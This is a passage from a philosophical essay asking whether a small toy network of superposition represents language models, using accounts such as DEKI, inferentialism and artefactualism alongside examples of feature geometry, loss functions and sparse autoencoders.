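The toy network is more immediately useful for testing methods. With 10 million features on each side, there are 100 trillion connections, so nobody can remove each one and measure the effect on the loss. Olah and colleagues used the toy network to compare less compute-intensive rules for guessing which connections are useful. For this purpose, it needs to resemble a language model only in the respects that affect which rule works best.

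### Which toy network is the right one?

Small changes to the toy network can produce very different results, so we have to decide which version should represent a language model. For example, the original loss penalises errors in every output, and under it a network without a ReLU never benefits from superposition. Suppose instead that only one feature is active at a time and the loss counts only the error on that feature. If all directions have length 1, the output for the active feature is exactly right, even if the other outputs are wrong. A network without a ReLU could then encode 100 features in two dimensions with no loss, by placing their directions 3.6° apart around a circle.

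Each neighbour of the active feature would have an output of 0.998, so the original loss would be very high. Someone who only wanted to know which feature is active could still find it by picking the largest output.

Language models instead train on cross-entropy, which requires converting their outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. If we did this with the 100 features on the circle, the active one would have a probability of only about 2%. Multiplying every output by 1,000 would raise that to about 78%. So close neighbours matter in a language model, but how much depends partly on how large its outputs can be, which we can't learn from the original toy network.

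The loss function also affects whether neurons respond to several features. Bricken and colleagues give the example of four features that never occur together, are equally common and predict four different tokens. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the cross-entropy is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to the first two, the cross-entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though the network has no superposition. With squared error, both arrangements may do equally well.

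This difference has already undermined one hopeful result. Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer found toy networks in which neurons could each respond to a single feature without any loss in performance, and suggested that this might hold more widely, at least in some limits. According to Bricken and colleagues, later work on more realistic tasks suggested that the result was specific to the toy task.

Researchers can also change the data. Elhage and colleagues tried correlated features, which were either all active or all inactive, and found that training places them at right angles if there is enough room, side by side if there isn't, and merges them into one direction if there is very little. A language model could show any of these arrangements and still fit the toy network, so anyone making a prediction would have to specify how much room the language model has.

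*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* uses more realistic data, in which each input is a list of binary values recording whether each word occurs in a piece of internet text. Suppose two words always occur together, and a network encodes both with the same vector, of length 1/√2. When the words are present, each output receives ½ from its own word and ½ from the other, which adds up to exactly 1. The interference helps here, so one dimension is enough for both words. In Elhage and colleagues' data, correlated features are active together but have independent values. If those values were 0.2 and 0.8, the same encoding would make both outputs 0.5, which is wrong for each.

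Networks trained on the word data formed clusters of related words and circular arrangements, particularly with weight decay. Researchers had seen such structures in language models, but the original toy network doesn't explain them. The new toy network therefore seems a better model of how correlations in text shape a language model's features.

Co-occurrence doesn't necessarily explain the clumps of features in Bricken and colleagues' transformer. The base64 feature for letters and the one for digits have similar directions, even though they should rarely be active on the same token. In the original toy network, features that are never active together tend to end up opposite each other. The two base64 features' similar effects on the next token seem to be a better explanation, but it wouldn't apply to a network that only has to reproduce which words are present, because that network doesn't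 predict a next token. A researcher could compare the two explanations by finding features that often occur together but have different effects, and checking how close their directions are.

None of these toy networks is right for every purpose. The original has the wrong loss and the wrong data for some questions about language models. A researcher who hasn't named the target can't explain why one version's failure matters and another's doesn't.

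### Writing a claim that can fail

A transfer claim is testable if its author states six things before the measurement. The claim below is an illustration based on Olah and colleagues' finding about seeds. Its thresholds are only examples, and nobody seems to have tested the claim in this form.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | One-layer transformers with 512 MLP neurons, trained on the same text as Bricken and colleagues' but from new seeds |
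| Scope | Features from autoencoders with 4,096 entries whose activity correlates above 0.9 between two transformers |
| Finding in the toy network | Networks trained from different seeds agree on useful weights but not on interference weights |
| Key | Carry over this contrast but not the sizes of the weights |
| Measurement | For each matching pair of features, leave out the 100 tokens that each promotes most, then correlate their effects on the remaining tokens |
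| Result that would refute the claim | The correlation is above 0.5 in most pairs |

The seeds have to be new because Olah and colleagues designed their toy network to match the original pair of transformers. The scope includes the autoencoder's size so that nobody can later blame a failure on the wrong size. The scope also limits what a failure would show, since the claim might still hold for features that another method finds.

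If the transformers passed, the reason could be interference, but random numbers left over from the start of training could also make two transformers disagree about unimportant tokens. Training them for longer would help to distinguish these explanations, because the leftover noise should fade, particularly with weight decay, while interference should remain.

We could fill in most of the same table for the claim that a particular language model's dimensionalities cluster at fixed fractions. We could name the model and the layer, use the same five fractions, and decide how far the values may fall from them. But we would have to leave the measurement blank until somebody finds a way to list the layer's features without choosing their number in advance.

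## Can the toy model teach us anything without representing a target?

Nobody can yet test whether a language model's features form pentagons, because nobody can list the features. This would matter less if the toy network could be valuable without being about language models. Two groups of philosophers think accounts like DEKI overemphasise a scientific model's target. Inferentialists start from the conclusions people draw with a model, and artefactualists start from what people can do with it. Neither group seems to have discussed the toy network in print, so the applications of their views below are interpretations.

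### Starting from the inferences

On the DEKI account, the shipbuilder can draw conclusions about the liner because the small hull represents it. Inferentialists instead explain the representation by the inferences, as some philosophers of language do. On the usual view, we can infer "there is an animal in the house" from "the dog is in the house" because of what "dog" and "animal" refer to. An inferentialist takes the inference as basic and uses it to explain what the words refer to.

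Mauricio Suárez's version for science, which Nguyen and Frigg discuss, has two conditions. The model's "representational force" must point to the target, and the model must allow competent and informed people to draw specific inferences about it. Anyone can make the force point somewhere by stipulation. Suárez doesn't call this denotation, partly because a model can't denote something that doesn't exist, and he wants to allow for models without actual targets. He declines to explain the two conditions further because he thinks representation has no deeper nature to discover.

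The toy network meets these conditions easily. Researchers already draw conclusions about language models from it, and one sentence would be enough to make them its target. Nobody has to explain how a random number comes to stand for a famous person. The toy network could also be wrong, because a conclusion that people draw from it correctly can still be false.

The philosopher Gabriele Contessa objects that such an account makes reasoning with models as mysterious as soothsaying. The objection has some force here, because we can infer from the toy network both that language models use superposition and that their features form pentagons. Elhage and colleagues consider the first much more likely to be true, but Suárez's two conditions don't explain why. The explanation would have to come from what competent and informed people know, and interpretability researchers are still trying to acquire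 that knowledge.

Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord have a more demanding version. As Sartori, in *Smugglers of reference*, describes it, a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. They list five things that together justify such a consequence. The table applies them to two claims from earlier sections:

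| What the inference needs | Part of a language model's loss is inversely proportional to its width | A language model's features form pentagons |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretation of the model's parts | Features are tokens | Coordinates are features, but their values have no scale |
| A derivation from the model | Yes, if the overlaps are small | Only for some settings of the toy network |
| Some measurement | Exponents fitted to open models | None so far |
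| No facts that refute or undercut it | Wider models usually also have more layers | Features in a one-layer transformer formed clumps |
| Relevance to a question about the target | How much a wider model would improve | Where to look for features |

By this standard, the toy network may represent language models with respect to their loss, but not with respect to pentagons. The standard is useful because it requires researchers to justify calling the toy network a model of language models, rather than simply declaring them its target.

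Khalifa, Millson and Risjord think this makes denotation unnecessary as a starting point. They compare "represents" with "true". When we call a sentence true, we endorse it without adding to its content. Similarly, when we call a model a representation of something, we endorse the inferences from one to the other.

### How reference comes back

Sartori replies that the five requirements already depend on reference to a target. Relevance is the clearest case, since we can't tell whether a result answers our question without knowing what the question is about. Idealisation also depends on a target, because a property of a model is idealised only relative to something else. For example, independent features are a simplification if the target is text, but an exact description if the target is the toy network's own data. So we can't decide whether the clumps count against the pentagons until we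 know which networks the claim is about.

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord answer that scientists describe the target while they build and use a model, and that this process determines what the conclusions are about. Sartori considers this denotation under another name. The answer is also hard to apply to the toy network in practice, because Elhage and colleagues' descriptions point to at least five targets.

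Sartori also argues that the definition excludes too much. From 1948, some physicists developed the steady-state model, in which the universe expands without having begun in a Big Bang. They worked on it for almost twenty years without knowing whether its predictions were correct, and most gave it up after astronomers detected radiation that it ruled out. The model seems to have represented the universe whether or not those physicists had justified any of its predictions. The toy network was in a similar position when it appeared, since its makers offered guesses for others to test.

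In another respect, the definition is too broad. We can learn from a hammer what sort of hand could hold it, but the hammer doesn't represent a hand. Similarly, if a toy network behaves as if its features were active half the time when they should be active 5% of the time, we can justifiably infer that the program generating its data has a fault. By this definition, the network would then represent that program. On DEKI it doesn't, because nobody uses the network to denote the program.

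These objections are convincing against eliminating reference, but they don't rule out all of inferentialism. Sartori accepts that a model may come to denote a target because people have drawn successful inferences about it. If the law about width keeps holding in new language models, researchers could come to treat the toy network mainly as a model of the layer that predicts the next token, regardless of what its makers intended.

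### What people can do with it

Artefactualists such as Tarja Knuuttila, Adrian Currie and Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira regard models as things that people build and manipulate for a purpose, like telescopes or thermometers. Sartori (2026) sets out and answers their arguments in *Representation and Artefactualism*.

Sanches de Oliveira argues that representation can't explain why models are useful, because bad models represent their targets too. The shipbuilder's barrel and the small hull both represent the liner, but only the hull helps the shipbuilder choose an engine. The hull's usefulness must therefore come from something else.

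Much of the toy network's usefulness comes from what people can do with it. Elhage and colleagues could set the sparsity, remove the ReLU, train a thousand copies and read off the direction of every feature. These advantages come from how they built the network and would be the same if language models had never existed.

Knuuttila gives an example of a model that teaches us something even though its target is hard to identify. The economist Milton Friedman drew causal conclusions from models in which monetary policy and inflation moved in certain cycles. In 1970, James Tobin built a model on very different, "ultra-Keynesian" assumptions and got the same cycles. This showed that the cycles couldn't establish Friedman's conclusions, whether or not any real economy worked like Tobin's model.

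Lecomte and colleagues' result is a close parallel from interpretability. Their networks don't have to resemble a language model to show that finding polysemantic neurons isn't enough to establish superposition.

Sartori agrees that Tobin wasn't trying to describe the actual mechanism, but thinks Tobin's model may still have a target, because it competes with Friedman's only if both are about real economies. A user could apply a key that turns "this happens in the model" into "this could happen in a real economy", and the model would then represent real economies as places where this could happen. By the same reasoning, a researcher who says that a language model's polysemantic neurons could have a cause other than superposition is making a claim about the language model.

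### How much of this can DEKI absorb?

Because DEKI allows for models without targets, Sartori can accept several uses of models that don't involve representing anything. In preliminary modelling, for example, scientists build a very simple model as a step towards a better one. Physicists did this while developing the modern theory of quarks.

Another such use is preparative experimentation. Biologists might, for example, develop a genetic technique on fruit flies and then use it on mice. They needn't treat the fly as a representation of a mouse. Interpretability researchers similarly test sparse autoencoders on toy networks whose features they know. But Sartori adds that a technique will transfer only if the fly and the mouse match in the relevant respects. The more theory the technique depends on, the more the biologists have to assume about both animals. Using a sparse autoencoder requires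 assuming a good deal about how networks encode features, so researchers soon have to ask whether the toy network resembles the networks they want to study.

Sartori counts measuring instruments as representations. Water fleas, for example, can show how toxic their surroundings are, but somebody needs a key to convert the fleas' condition into a level of toxicity. On this view, a sparse autoencoder used on a language model also represents that model, and researchers need a key to match the autoencoder's entries to the model's features. Sparse autoencoders are used to check claims from the toy network, so the same questions about representation apply to both.

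Sartori agrees with Sanches de Oliveira that being a representation doesn't make a model successful. But he thinks DEKI is still useful because it breaks the success into parts that we can examine. The barrel denotes the liner just as well as the hull does, but nobody has a reliable key from the resistance on a barrel to the resistance on a liner. This is a good reply, and it points to a weakness in artefactualism, since knowing only that both objects are tools doesn't explain why one of them works.

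Artefactualists do seem to describe the test bench better, though. A researcher can check whether an autoencoder recovers five known directions without interpreting the five coordinates as words or people. Under DEKI, the toy network isn't a model without an interpretation, yet the researcher can still use it for this test. Sartori wants to find some interpretation in every use of a model, but one would add nothing to this experiment.

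### Is there a theory behind the toy network?

Even if a toy model has a target, it may show only how something could happen. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) connects this to whether the model belongs to a well-confirmed theory.

They call a toy model embedded if it is a model of such a theory. For example, we can use Newton's laws to calculate the Earth's orbit as if the Sun and the Earth were the only bodies in space. The result is approximately right, and we can use the same laws to add the other planets back. An embedded model can therefore give "how-actually" understanding if the theory justifies the simplifications and the explanation is at least approximately true.

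Autonomous toy models don't belong to a well-confirmed theory of their subject. Schelling's board is one example. Another comes from econophysics, a field that uses statistical physics to study economies. In this model, trades between people work like collisions between gas molecules, and people have no property except their money. Two people meet at random, pool their money and split it at random. If they start with 30 and 70 coins and the first person's random share is 0.2, they leave with 20 and 80. After many such meetings, the distribution of money has the same general shape as incomes in many real economies. But the physics of gases isn't a confirmed theory of economies, so Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the model explains only how such a distribution could arise.

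The best candidate for a theory behind the toy network is the mathematics of compressed sensing. In the pentagon, suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The hidden vector h then points to the first corner. A decoder that searches for the shortest list of active features that could have produced h would find only feature 1, with no error. The toy network makes an error of 0.19 on the same input because its only nonlinearity is a ReLU.

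If features 1 and 3 are both active at value 1, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.618 that points exactly at corner 2. Feature 2 alone at 0.618 would produce the same h. No decoder could tell the two inputs apart, so a better decoder wouldn't make the pentagon work for inputs that aren't sparse enough.

Compressed sensing therefore explains well what the hidden vector can store. But it is a body of theorems, not an empirical theory of neural networks, so we can't use it to predict which features occur in text or what arrangement training will find. To learn what happens when features are correlated, we have to train new networks. We can't derive the answer from theory, as astronomers can when they add another planet to a model. Researchers in econophysics were in the same position when they let the people in their model save part of their money before each exchange. The new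 model fitted the income data better, but they had no theory that predicted this.

The toy network is perhaps most like the MIT bag model in physics, which treats a particle made of quarks as a hard sphere with the quarks moving freely inside. The full theory of quarks is extremely hard to solve at low energies. The bag model takes one central idea from that theory, that quarks are confined, and physicists justify the model with an informal story about how it relates to the theory. Reutlinger and colleagues class the model as autonomous and leave open what kind of understanding it gives. The toy network similarly takes from compressed sensing the idea that sparse lists can be compressed into shorter ones, and adds a training method that the theorems of compressed sensing don't cover.

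So the toy network is embedded at most in part, and for now it gives how-possibly understanding of language models. This could change, because Reutlinger and colleagues claim only that some autonomous models fail to explain what actually happens. One way to show that the toy network does explain what happens in language models would be to show that everything it leaves out makes no difference. That won't work for the network's geometry, since correlations between features affect the shapes. It might work for superposition itself, which still occurs under many changes to the data.

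How-possibly understanding also requires that scientists can grasp the model. The toy network is easy to grasp because they can work through a pentagon on paper. A more realistic version might be harder to grasp. For example, Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone could take in the whole of a sociologist's model of unemployment in Stockholm, which had 87,924 simulated people based on real demographic data.

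The toy model still needs a target. Reutlinger and colleagues define toy models partly by their reference to a target phenomenon, such as segregation. For the toy network, that phenomenon would presumably be polysemantic neurons in real networks. A how-possibly explanation would still be about those neurons, though it would commit us to weaker claims about them.

### Trained networks as models of moles

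The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientists' machine-learning models work like highly idealised toy models. One of her examples is a network that classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless. Its designers shrank the photographs to 299 by 299 pixels, and the network processes them in ways that have little to do with how skin cancer develops. On a similarity view, it might not represent skin cancer at all. Sullivan replies that we could still draw true conclusions about moles from the network if we had the right key for interpreting it, much as we can learn what someone looks like from a photograph with inverted colours. If the evidence linking the network to real moles is weak, we may learn from it only what the signs of cancer could be.

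Sullivan asks whether a trained network represents the thing it makes predictions about, such as a mole, whereas we have been asking whether one small network represents other networks. Someone could accept everything she says about the mole classifier and still doubt that the toy network represents that classifier.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, asks the same question as Sullivan. He thinks trained networks represent their targets because people take the numbers at the input and output to stand for real quantities, such as a person's height in centimetres. The toy network's inputs are random numbers that don't stand for any real quantity. So even if Duede is right about trained networks in general, the toy network doesn't represent anything in this way until somebody interprets its inputs.

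### What one small network can settle

The testing problem arises when we draw a conclusion about some other network. Of the claims below, only the first avoids it:

| Claim | Is it about other networks? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A network can encode five features in two dimensions | No | A mistake in the experiment |
| Superposition could explain the polysemantic neurons in a certain layer | Yes | Evidence that the layer has no more features than dimensions |
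| A method that finds the features of toy networks also works on language models | Yes | Failures on language models, which are hard to recognise without knowing the features |
| The features of a language model form pentagons | Yes | A complete list of its features without pentagons |

An inferentialist could avoid the word "denotes" in the last three rows, and an artefactualist could call the toy network a tool, but both would still have to say which networks the claims are about.

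The existence result in the first row can still affect how we reason about language models. Suppose an engineer has found 4,000 features in a layer with 4,000 dimensions and concludes that the list is complete, because no network can encode more features than it has dimensions. That premise is about all networks, so the toy network is enough to refute it, even if it doesn't resemble a language model. The engineer's argument therefore fails, although the list may still be complete.

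Researchers could extend the existence result without claiming that the toy network represents anything. For example, they could train a small transformer on artificial data with known features and check whether it encodes more features than it has dimensions. If it did, the engineer's premise would be false for transformers too, but the experiment wouldn't show whether Claude does the same.
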